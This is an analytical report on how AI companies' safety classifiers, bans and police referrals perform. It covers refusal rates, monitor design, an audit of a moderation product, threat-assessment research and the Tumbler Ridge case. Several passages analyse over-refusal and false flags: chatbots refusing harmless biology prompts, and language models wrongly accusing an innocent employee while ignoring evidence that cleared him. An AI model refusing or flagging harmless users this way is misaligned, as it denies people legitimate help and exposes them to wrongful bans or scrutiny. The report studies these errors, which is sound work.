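Anthropic compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but most of that drop came from something other than the new architecture. The first row of the table is the 2025 design rebuilt with newer settings, and it refused only 0.073%. The 0.38% also counts conversations while the 0.05% counts queries, and a conversation with many queries has more chances to trigger a refusal. The final system refuses more than the two designs before it, though it also let the testers through less often.

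### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate counts both correct and mistaken refusals. A rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals per 100 million queries. Because nearly all queries are harmless, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05% if all of those refusals were mistakes, and zero if none were. The refusal rate is therefore roughly the highest the false-positive rate could be.

It is consistent with any precision from 0% to 100%. To measure precision, someone would have to read a sample of the refused exchanges and judge them, and the result would depend on whether they applied the rule test or the intent test.

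The testers' results show how well the filter withstands skilled people who are trying to defeat it. They don't show how sensitive it is to the dangerous queries that occur in real traffic, and they don't establish its precision either.

An average refusal rate over all traffic also does not show which users are refused. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of queries concern biology or chemistry and that these account for all the refusals. Then 5% of those queries are refused, a hundred times the average, and a microbiology student would notice refusals every week. Cunningham and colleagues did find that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

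Developers partly choose a filter's refusal rate, because they set the threshold at which it refuses. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the exchange classifier and the system it replaced so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, one refused 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic and the other 0.073%. A filter's refusal rate on one company's users is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another's.

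As noted in the previous section, a second check can't do much good unless its errors are independent of the first's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did. That is encouraging for the two-stage design, but they measured agreement on testers' attempts to get forbidden answers, so the finding is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms.

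These figures apply only where the classifiers are running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The classifiers therefore produced no false positives in those exchanges, but they also could not detect any misuse.

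### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI also screens in two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model assesses whether the conversation is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first stage differs by checking for signs of an attempt to get forbidden help.

In OpenAI's design, the first-stage classifier detects only whether a conversation concerns biology, so a flag on a harmless biology student's conversation is correct. The reasoning model then determines whether the student gets an answer, which means the system's false-positive rate depends almost entirely on how that model handles harmless biology conversations. The company must pay to run this more expensive model on every biology conversation, but users are never refused an answer because of a crude topic filter alone.

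A sensitivity figure for one stage can overstate how much the whole system catches. If the topic classifier recognized 90% of dangerous biology conversations and the reasoning model caught 90% of the ones it received, a company could truthfully report 90% sensitivity for each stage, but the whole system would catch only 81%.

OpenAI has since added to the monitor. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having high capability in biology and chemistry, and the company built extra safeguards for them. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, describes these safeguards as a topic classifier that covers cybersecurity as well as biology, followed by the reasoning model, plus classifiers that read the internal activations of the two larger models. If the activation classifiers detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides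 whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm from these classifiers may therefore only delay the answer briefly.

### Refusals by the model itself

Outside testers usually can't see a company's flags, but they can see whether a chatbot answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results on BioTIER, a set of biology prompts that are harmless, dual-use (with both peaceful and harmful applications) or high-risk. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones. The best performers on the test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones.

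Sol refused about 1% of safe biology prompts, and its more obvious weakness was answering questions it should have refused. But if 1 biology question in 1,000 were high-risk, about 94% of Sol's refusals would still fall on harmless questions. The 1% rate also covers only prompts that the testers considered clearly safe. People disagree much more about dual-use prompts, where a refusal might be a mistake or what the company wanted.

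OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. The comparison used difficult requests, some from real use and some from testers. Changing the threshold alone could not have improved both. But users cannot learn from this comparison how often either model will refuse a harmless question about chemistry or firearms.

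The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether ten chatbots would help plan violence, examining 720 responses. OpenAI objected to the test, but even a version that satisfied OpenAI would not measure the accuracy of flags, because a chatbot can refuse a request without anyone flagging the account, or answer one that a monitor then flags. A high rate of helpful answers is evidence that the model's training failed, but it doesn't establish whether the company noticed the requests.

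### An outside audit of a safety filter

Some companies buy their screening from a specialist. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited one such product, Tuteliq Detect, which platforms with young users can use to screen messages. Its makers had not published a false-positive rate for harmless text. The audit covered payment fraud, recruiting people to move stolen money, manipulation to obtain access or information, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. None of these is a weapons category, so the figures can't simply be applied to weapons flags. The same method could be used to test weapons classifiers, and it is a much harder test than counting refusals.

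Tuzhykov used 2,332 invented messages and conversations, about half of them harmful. Most of the harmless ones were written to resemble the harmful ones. Some were ordinary messages on the same topic, such as a bank's legitimate fraud warning. Others were harmful messages with only the harmful part removed, such as the request for money. A case counted as flagged if the software recommended some action, such as review by a moderator.

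On English text, the software flagged 88.6% of the harmful cases and 1.3% of the harmless ones. The false-positive rate ranged from zero in three categories to 4.3% for manipulation. Tuzhykov calculated that if 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories with false positives. The software flagged no harmless cases in the other three, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, about one flag in five would be correct.

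Because the harmless cases were so hard to classify, these figures probably understate the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary traffic. But planned attacks are far rarer than 1 message in 100, which would lower precision.

The mistakes clustered in the minimal edits. Across all languages, the software wrongly flagged 10 of 171 minimal edits, but only 8 of 624 ordinary messages on the same topic. It flagged none of the 133 educational texts or 126 accounts of past incidents. If weapons software behaved the same way, a teacher explaining how an attack happened would be unlikely to be flagged. The people most at risk would be those whose words differ from a real plan in only one or two details, such as fiction writers.

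The software flagged 95.1% of messages from the person doing the harm, but only 63.6% of messages from bystanders reporting that someone else was being harmed. The product has settings for reports of harm that might have improved the second result, but Tuzhykov did not use them for these messages.

The audit also tested Ukrainian, where the false-positive rate was 4.3% on text originally written in that language. Tuzhykov is cautious about reading this as bias against Ukrainian speakers. The margins of error for English and Ukrainian overlap, and all seven false positives were minimal edits. On Ukrainian translations of the English cases, the rate was 0.8%. The Ukrainian edits may have kept more of the harmful wording than intended, or the software may classify such edits less accurately in Ukrainian, but the 36 tested are too few to tell. Sensitivity was no lower in Ukrainian than in English.

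Two further results are reasons not to rely on a single published figure. When Tuzhykov ran the same cases three times, 3.2% of them got a different decision at least once, so decisions on borderline cases depended partly on chance. The software also did worse on text from an unfamiliar source. It flagged about nine in ten of the harmful cases written by Claude and Gemini, which wrote nearly all of the cases. On a small set written by Qwen, a Chinese model, it flagged only 19 of 28 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 2 of 26 harmless ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the main results overstate the software's accuracy, and real people's writing might differ even more from the Claude and Gemini text.

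The maker of Tuteliq hired the company that commissioned and paid for the audit. Tuzhykov reports that the maker could correct factual errors but had no control over the conclusions. This is easier to believe because the results are unflattering and the test cases are available on request.

### Equal scores, very different burdens

Companies and researchers often sum up a classifier with its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

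F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations, with recall, the share of real violations that are flagged. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high. But it doesn't count how many harmless people the classifier correctly left unflagged, and it can cover only the last stage of a process, leaving out what happened earlier.

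Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, provides a striking example. Flynt simulated 51 days at a company whose staff included a disgruntled employee and a malicious one, and gave ten language models the records of logins, messages and file transfers. Each model first picked out employees who deserved a closer look, then studied those employees' records and gave a verdict on each. (A third employee, who was merely careless, was outside the main scores.)

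DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had a final F1 score of 0.80. Each found the two culprits and wrongly flagged one other person, for a precision of two thirds and a sensitivity of 100%. To measure false positives, Flynt also gave the models records from before anyone had done anything wrong. DeepSeek flagged 1 of the 48 innocent employees (2.1%), and Llama flagged 39 (81.3%).

In the main test, Llama sent 41 people on for investigation to find two culprits, while DeepSeek sent three. The later stage cleared nearly all of Llama's suspects, so the two models' final scores match. An AI company could report that most of its referrals were sound without mentioning how many harmless users' chats its staff had read to find them, so a score for referrals needs to come with a false-positive rate for the flags.

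The one person whom both models wrongly accused was a victim of the malicious employee, who had phoned him and then logged in to his account, making his records look suspicious. Eight of the ten models, from several developers, accused him. The records also showed him working normally on his own devices at the same time. The eight models detected this but did not take it into account, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 attributed the suspicious activity to somebody else using his account and cleared him. Using another developer's model to check the first therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check, and in this case it would often have repeated the mistake.

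Flynt's test is a single simulation with two culprits, and another simulation might rank the models differently. The culprits were also about 4% of the staff, a far higher share than any chatbot company will see among its users. But the gap between 1 and 39 innocent employees is too large for these limitations to matter much to the main point.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Counts of bans and appeals come from real users, but they may not give a reliable error rate. Anthropic has published these figures for four half-year periods, covering violations of every kind.

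| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Anthropic reversed about 4% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2024 and about 3% in early 2025. In the figures that Anthropic published in July 2026, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, but reversals rose about 25-fold. The ratios are approximate because an appeal may concern a ban from an earlier period.

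The reversal rate differs from the false-positive rate in what it counts and in what it divides by:

reversal rate = successful appeals / all appeals

false-positive rate = wrongly banned users / all harmless users

The reversal rate is the share of appealed bans that a company overturns, while the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless users that it bans. A company that banned ten harmless people out of 100 million would have a tiny false-positive rate. If all ten appealed and won, and nobody else appealed, its reversal rate would be 100%.

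The reversal rate is closer to the share of bans that are wrong, but it is a poor estimate of that too. If the 42,000 successful appeals in the first half of 2026 were the only mistakes, 0.4% of bans were wrong. That is surely too low, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and some innocent people will not have bothered. If bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, 10.6% were wrong, or about 1.2 million accounts. That may be too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than people who know they broke the rules.

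Even those two figures depend on the appeal reviewers being right. Reviewers may repeat the original mistake, or leniently restore an account that was correctly banned under the rules.

Comparing companies is also difficult. In February 2026 Agence Europe reported European Commission figures showing that online platforms had overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years. Anthropic's rate of 10.6% is much lower, but that could mean more accurate bans, stricter reviewers or a different mix of cases. Many of the platforms' decisions removed a single post, while Anthropic's figures concern whole accounts.

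OpenAI's main transparency page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. The company files data on moderation and complaints in the European Union. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that a warning counts as a suspension of service in these data, and that several actions over one piece of content count separately. Dividing complaints by suspensions would therefore mix people who lost access with people who only received a warning.

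A company could estimate its share of wrongful bans by asking new reviewers to judge a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. It would need to report the results for weapons bans separately, because even a high error rate among a few thousand of them would barely change the overall rate for 11.4 million bans.

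## What separates people who attack from people who only talk about it?

Most people who attack prepare first, and preparation is better evidence of danger than a threat. But many people who show signs of preparation never hurt anyone, so these signs are more useful for deciding whom to investigate than for deciding who is dangerous. A chat log may contain planning that nobody else has seen, but it usually lacks the facts an assessor would need to tell whether the user could or would carry out an attack.

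### Making a threat and posing one

Behavioral threat assessment is the practice of judging from someone's conduct and circumstances whether they are moving towards violence. The US Secret Service, which protects the president, pioneered it. Much of the early evidence comes from *Assassination in the United States* by Fein and Vossekuil (1999), a psychologist and an agent at the Secret Service. They studied all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or to have approached one intending to attack. They gathered court, medical and other records and interviewed 24 of the 83.

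The study found no profile of an assassin. The attackers and would-be attackers were 16 to 73 years old, almost half had attended college or graduate school, and few had arrests for violent crime. But every attack or near-attack followed an understandable process of thinking and planning, which other people could often have noticed.

Direct threats were a poor guide to who would attack. In their handbook for the police, *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (1998), Fein and Vossekuil report that none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 people studied had directly threatened the target or a law enforcement agency. Yet two thirds had said or written something, to relatives, friends or colleagues or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

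*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Some people do both, many who make threats don't pose one, and some who pose a threat never make one.

The Secret Service also learned why people come to its attention without getting close to an attack. Some want publicity or want to get someone else into trouble. Some prisoners want a transfer, and some people want help, including help to stop themselves from becoming violent. A reviewer at an AI company has to consider all of these motives, and also whether the user may be writing a novel or testing the chatbot.

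Fein and Vossekuil caution that attacking a governor is a different kind of behavior from murdering a parent or neighbor, so their finding about direct threats may not apply to a man who threatens his former wife.

### From grievance to attack

Threat assessors often describe the approach to an attack as a pathway. *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)*, a 2026 dataset paper, credits this model to Calhoun and Weston. *Warning Behaviors* (Sundermier, 2016) lists six stages. Someone feels wronged (grievance), comes to see violence as an answer (ideation), looks into targets and methods (research and planning), obtains what the plan requires (preparation), tries to get past the target's protection (breach), and attacks.

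A grievance is weak evidence of danger because nearly everyone has one at some time. Preparation is stronger evidence because it takes effort and has fewer innocent explanations. People can stop or turn back at any stage, so Fein and colleagues want an assessor to judge whether the person is moving towards an attack or away from one.

The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It used the 63 cases with the most official investigative material, according to Ellifritz in *Active Killer Pre-Attack Behavior*. The figure for planning time covers only 34 cases. In 77% of them, the shooter planned for a week or longer (Ideastream Public Media, 2018). Planning here includes deciding to use violence and choosing a target, so some of it may have happened only in the shooter's head.

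Most of the shooters lived with other people or had social ties, and nearly all had behaved in ways that worried someone close to them, according to Security Magazine's *FBI Report Details Commonalities Among Active Shooters*. Choosing the cases with the fullest files may have exaggerated these proportions, because a file is likely to be fuller when more witnesses noticed something.

A week is long enough for a company to notice a plan if the user writes about it. Arthur Bremer, who shot Governor George Wallace in 1972, kept a diary suggesting that he first meant to kill President Nixon and switched targets after failing to get into position. A chat log can record a plan in the same way, but a company can read it before the attack. The soldier who died in the Las Vegas explosion had asked ChatGPT where he could get supplies on his route from Colorado to Nevada, according to The Star. Because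 his question was about a particular journey, it is better evidence of a plan than a general question about explosives.

### Telling somebody first

Leakage occurs when a would-be attacker reveals the intent to a third party before the attack. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) looked for leakage among 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Each shooting killed at least four people. The researchers used public sources such as diaries, court records and news reports.

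They found leakage by 79 of the shooters, or 46.5%. Only 35, about one shooter in five, had spoken specifically of a shooting. The other 44 had threatened violence in more general terms. Leakage was much more common among young shooters. Of the 13 people who attacked elementary, middle or high schools, 12 had leaked. The true totals may be higher, since some disclosures never became public.

These numbers support OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a named target, weapon or date before it makes a referral. A company that waited for a specific plan would miss most of the shooters who leaked their intent, though it would also refer fewer harmless people.

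Peterson and colleagues also asked why shooters leak their plans. They compared two explanations, a cry for help and a wish for fame, and the evidence favored the cry for help. Shooters were more likely to leak if they had been suicidal before the attack or had a history of counseling. Of the 49 with a history of counseling, 36 leaked. Shooters who sought fame were not more likely to leak. Peterson and colleagues concluded that criminal charges could make the person's crisis worse, and that a bad response to leakage would discourage other people from disclosing their plans.

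Of the 79 who leaked, 52 did so in person and 10 online. The data predate today's chatbots, so they can't be used to estimate how many attackers would tell a chatbot or how many harmless people would write something similar.

Whether a message to a chatbot counts as leakage depends on who might read it. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of a related idea, requires that people who might disapprove could observe the behavior in time to intervene. Meloy (2011) similarly limits leakage to disclosures that professionals could discover before the attack, even if the person did not consciously want them to. A flagged conversation could meet both conditions. But someone who confides in a friend knows that the friend may object or call the police, while a chatbot user may believe that no one will read the message, so the same words may not be equally good evidence in both cases.

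Some attackers disclose nothing until it is too late to stop them. Robert Bowers often posted on the social network Gab before he attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study, found only one post that qualified as leakage, which he published about a minute before the attack.

### How strong are the warning signs?

Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) proposed eight warning behaviors, of which leakage is one. Most research on these behaviors concerns people who had already attacked, but Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, compared people who became violent with people who didn't. They recruited 257 adults online who admitted having threatened violence between 2015 and 2020, and asked which of the behaviors they had shown. After the threat, 133 committed or attempted violence and 124 did not.

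The next table gives the share of each group that reported each behavior. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the first share divided by the second.

| Behavior | Meaning | Violent | Not violent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
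| Identification | Identifying with soldiers, police or earlier attackers | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Novel aggression | A first violent act, separate from the plan, that tests the person's ability | 62% | 15% | 4.1 |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intent | 61% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave only violence | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |
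| Direct threat | Threatening the target directly | 83% | 73% | 1.1 |

Direct threats barely distinguished the people who were violent from those who were not, but everyone in the study had made some kind of threat, which left little room for a difference. The other seven behaviors were two to four times as common in the violent group.

The ratios can't be multiplied together, because people who showed one behavior tended to show others. When Almond and colleagues analyzed all eight behaviors together, only pathway behavior, energy bursts and novel aggression contributed significantly, each roughly tripling or quadrupling the odds of violence. Leakage had the highest ratio on its own but added little once those three were known. In this analysis, a person with all three had about 40 times the odds of a person with none.

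That is a large difference, but violence is far less common among an AI company's users than it was among the people in this study. Of the 114 people who reported pathway behavior, 91 (80%) became violent. If only 1% of people who make threats became violent and the ratio stayed the same, the figure for those who reported pathway behavior would be 3.6%. Even this example assumes a group of people who have made threats, among whom violence is much more common than among chatbot users in general.

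The ratios may be too high because the participants were paid volunteers describing their own past behavior, and those willing to admit violence may also have been more willing to admit everything else. The study counted pushing and slapping as violence, and only 24 people reported an actual or attempted homicide. The results therefore apply more to ordinary violence than to massacres. They apply even less to CBRN weapons, where preparation might resemble ordinary laboratory work.

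Other comparisons have produced less consistent results. Meloy (2012) described a small German study in which school shooters were much more likely than students who had only made threats to show pathway behavior, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last-resort behavior. But Almond and colleagues note that such comparisons found no difference in leakage. In studies of terrorists, energy bursts and novel aggression were associated with violence in one sample and with nonviolence in another.

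### Studies that start from attackers

Most of this research starts with people who attacked and looks back for warning signs, without checking how many other people showed the same signs. This is a serious weakness because even if nine in ten attackers had been angry and lonely, we would still need to know how many angry, lonely people never attack.

*Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a 2025 review, calls fixation a significant risk factor in many mass-casualty attacks but says that it does not predict violence on its own. Many people are preoccupied with a sports team, a celebrity or their own children without being violent.

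Studying plots that failed doesn't solve the problem either. In 2021 the Secret Service published a study of 67 plots against American schools that were thwarted between 2006 and 2018. All 100 students involved had taken at least some first steps towards an attack, according to TCTA's *Secret Service releases report on thwarted plots to attack schools*. Many had suffered bullying, depression or stress at home. The agency found several of the same factors in attacks that went ahead, Barr reports in *‘Targeted violence’ against schools preventable*.

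The study is good evidence that people can stop a plot when they notice it, and the informants probably saved lives. An earlier federal guide, *Threat Assessment in Schools* by Fein, Vossekuil and colleagues, also found that other children knew about most school attacks beforehand. But both groups in the 2021 comparison had planned violence, so schools can't use it to distinguish a plotter from a bullied, depressed student who has planned nothing. It also leaves out plots that students abandoned without anyone discovering them.

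We also don't know how many of the 100 students would have attacked. Meloy calls this a paradox of the field, because after an intervention we never learn what the person would otherwise have done.

The best remedy would be to record people's warning signs first and then follow those people over time. Almond and colleagues describe a notable lack of such studies in threat assessment. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review from December 2025, ranks these studies as the most robust and those that look back through publicly available information as the least robust.

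### How common are the signs among everyone else?

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. The terrorists had already been coded for many possible risk indicators, which the researchers turned into survey questions for the comparison group.

They asked 706 people the more sensitive questions directly. Of these, 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others, 7.1% had searched online for extremist material, and 19.6% had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda. About 11% had interacted with extremists online, and 3.3% had access to a stockpile of weapons.

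If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users resembled these respondents, about 115 million of them would have expressed a desire to hurt others. The real number may differ, because the respondents were paid members of an online panel and not a representative sample even of their own countries. But it would have to be thousands of times smaller before such a statement became a useful reason to call the police.

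The terrorists were more likely than the comparison group to have expressed a desire to hurt others and to have access to a stockpile of weapons, and on average they showed more of the sensitive indicators. But Clemmow and colleagues found no reliable difference in how many had engaged with propaganda by lone-actor terrorists, such as manifestos. Reading a manifesto is therefore poor evidence that someone wants to kill, though it could easily trigger a flag.

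The general population reported more everyday stresses, such as money problems, bereavement and broken promises, than researchers found among the terrorists. Part of that difference is probably due to how the data were collected. Survey respondents described their own lives, while researchers took the terrorists' histories from court papers and news reports, which seldom mention things like broken promises. Clemmow and colleagues conclude that no single factor easily separates terrorists from other people, and that combinations of factors matter more.

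To encourage honesty, the researchers also tested an indirect method in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them. For many items, this produced estimates below 0%, so they used the direct answers instead. The resulting rates may still be too low because people hide things.

*The Inherent Limits of Predicting School Violence* (Mulvey and Cauffman, 2001) argues that school shootings are so rare that attempts to pick out future shooters are bound to have limited success and can harm the students they single out.

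### Transient and substantive threats

A school can respond sensibly to a threat without predicting who will become a killer. Under guidelines that the psychologist Dewey Cornell developed in Virginia, a team of school staff first decides whether a student's threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke or a burst of anger with no lasting intent, and the student can usually resolve it by explaining and apologizing. A substantive threat involves a continuing intent to hurt someone, so the school acts to protect the possible victim and, if the threat is very serious, investigates further.

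Cornell, Allen and Fan tested the method in a randomized trial published in 2012. Some schools adopted it and others kept their usual approach to discipline. In the schools that used the method, students who made threats were more likely to receive counseling and a meeting with their parents, and less likely to receive a long suspension or a transfer to another school.

The trial is good evidence that schools can respond to threats less harshly. It does not show how accurately the teams sort threats, because serious attacks are too rare for a trial of this size to detect a difference. Researchers also still need to examine whether racial minorities and disabled students fare as well as others under threat assessment.

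Peterson and colleagues argue that a team that concentrates on specific or substantive threats may miss chances to help, because shooters often leak only vague intentions. This worry is reasonable if the school stops paying attention to a student once it labels the threat transient, but less so if the student still gets counseling.

An AI company would have more trouble using the method. School staff can ask a student what a remark meant, watch the reaction and speak to the parents the same afternoon. OpenAI describes no such step, so it may dismiss a remark, ban the user or call the police without finding out whether the remark was a joke.

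### What a chat log adds, and what it lacks

Fein and colleagues tell investigators to use several sources, including interviews with the subject, the subject's writings, people who know the subject, and official records. A chat log is one of the subject's writings, and it can be unusually informative because people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from their families. Because every message is dated, a reviewer can also see whether violent remarks are becoming more frequent or more specific, or whether they stopped a month ago.

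The log also includes the chatbot's replies. Fein and colleagues consider whether a person's surroundings discourage or permit violence, and the chatbot may be part of those surroundings for an isolated user. A user who drops the subject after a refusal is in a different position from one whom the chatbot has encouraged.

Other important facts are usually missing, such as whether the user owns a gun, has a violent past, or has frightened a relative. Lior adds in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that the people who review flagged chats are not clinicians, and that even trained mental health professionals find violence hard to predict.

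In a hypothetical conversation with a chatbot, a man who has lost his warehouse job blames his former manager by name. Over a month, he asks the chatbot to help him appeal the dismissal. He then asks how people who attacked their workplaces explained themselves, and whether his state has a waiting period for buying a handgun. When he loses the appeal, he writes, "Maybe they'll listen once it's on the news." The next day he asks for help with his résumé.

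The questions in the next table are adapted from Fein and Vossekuil's handbook.

| Assessor's question | In the log | Not in the log |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the remark? | He had just lost his appeal | Whether he was joking, venting or deciding |
| Has he told anyone what he intends? | One vague remark to the chatbot | What he has said to family, friends or former colleagues |
| Is he interested in attackers or weapons? | One question about each | Whether he owns a gun or has tried to buy one |
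| Has he approached the target? | Nothing | Whether he has followed the manager or returned to the warehouse |
| Is he desperate or suicidal? | He has lost his job and his appeal | His mental health, his finances and how he coped with earlier losses |
| Are people who know him worried? | Nothing | Any account except his own |
| Do his actions match his story? | He is working on his résumé | Whether he is really applying for jobs |

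The man has a grievance, and his remark might be leakage. The handgun question might be preparation, or he might want a gun for protection, as many Americans do. "On the news" could mean a shooting or taking his story to a reporter.

The résumé is some evidence that he expects a future, and a careful assessor would count it in his favor. It doesn't clear him, because Fein and Vossekuil found that some would-be assassins kept up an appearance of normal life while they planned. But ignoring it would be just as wrong. Eight of the ten language models in Flynt's test made that mistake when they ignored the evidence that cleared an innocent employee.

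Suppose a reviewer estimates a 1% chance that the man will attack. Almond and colleagues' ratios give a rough idea of how much new facts would change that estimate, although the ratios come from people who had made threats and mostly concern less serious violence. If an investigator learned that the man had begun preparing an attack, the estimate would rise to 3.6%. If he had also recently committed his first act of violence, it would rise to at most 13%, and probably less because the two signs tend to occur together. If the investigator instead established that he had made no preparations, it would fall to about 0.4%.

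Nothing in the chat justifies that last reduction, because someone who doesn't mention buying a gun may still have bought one. A reviewer who has only the log will therefore find it easier to become more suspicious of users than to clear them, since they can write incriminating things but seldom have a reason to prove their innocence to a chatbot.

At 1%, the man is below the earlier illustrative threshold of 9% for a police visit, but his case is worth investigating rather than dismissing. Staff could look at his other conversations and public posts, but they probably couldn't find out whether he had bought a gun or what his sister thinks. The police could, but only after a referral. OpenAI had to make a similar judgment about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker.

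Even then, the police would have to decide how to approach him. Fein and colleagues generally favor an interview when the subject has met the target face to face or has sent a threat. An interview can bring out the subject's side of the story and make clear that the behavior has to stop. But they warn that it can push a desperate, suicidal person to act before the authorities intervene. Nothing in the log suggests that the man has confronted or threatened his former manager, so it might be wiser to speak first to someone who knows him.

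## When do AI companies call the police, and what has followed?

OpenAI calls the police when its staff judge that a user poses an imminent and credible risk to others, and it now accepts vaguer evidence of that risk than it did in mid-2025. Anthropic allows itself to call the police in an emergency but has not published a threshold for doing so. The referrals that have become public were followed by several arrests and a guilty plea. In another case, a man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested or charged him by then. Too few referrals are public, and the reports of them are too incomplete, to show how often a referral is wrong.

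### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town of 2,700 people, for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The flagged conversations were about gun violence.

OpenAI considered referring a user to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but its employees disagreed about whether it should, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. According to AI CERTs, a commercial site that summarizes the Journal's report, employees argued for several days on the company's internal chat. Some pointed to recent mass shootings. Senior policy staff answered that there was no verified plan or timeline, and several reviewers worried that wrongful referrals would discourage vulnerable people from seeking help. These details are second-hand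 and may be unreliable, but OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral and decided against one. It banned the account instead.

When a company bans a user without telling the police, it stops seeing what the user writes just after becoming worried about them, and the police don't learn of the concern. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who come back, but it missed this user's second account. O'Leary admitted in the letter to the Canadian minister that the company found out about the account only after the user's name became public.

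On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at a local secondary school before killing herself. The RCMP said she had a history of contact with police over her mental health. OpenAI gave the RCMP information about her after the shooting.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI. In the February 26 letter that followed, O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which OpenAI's software flags violent activity. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) quotes British Columbia's premier, David Eby, calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".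 The province has since sued OpenAI.

By the attack test, the flag and the ban were right, and the decision not to refer her was a false negative. But the reviewers may have applied their own rule correctly. OpenAI asked whether the danger was imminent, and the attack was eight months away. Even a reviewer who foresaw it could have concluded that the case did not meet the rule, read literally. The rule may have been the bigger problem, because a company that waits until an attack is close leaves the police very little time to prevent it.

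### A looser threshold

According to The Independent, in June 2025 OpenAI referred a user to the police only if the case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that staff had looked at the Tumbler Ridge account and found no "credible and imminent planning".

OpenAI's criteria for referring users to the police are now "more flexible". The company may refer someone who does "not discuss the target, means, and timing of planned violence" if there may still be a "potential risk of imminent violence". The change seems to have begun before the killings, since O'Leary said the company worked on it with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts several months before the letter.

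In its April 2026 policy, OpenAI still required an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the official standard looks much the same as before. But reviewers who once looked for signs of a plan can now infer that risk from less evidence.

The effect on innocent users depends on how many more of them OpenAI refers for each additional attacker. In the earlier example, investigators receive the cases of 720 attackers and about 9,000 harmless users, and refer 80% of the attackers and 2% of the harmless users. Suppose looser criteria raise those shares to 90% and 6%.

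| | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criteria | 576 | 180 | 76% |
| Looser criteria | 648 | 540 | 55% |
| Additional referrals only | 72 | 360 | 17% |

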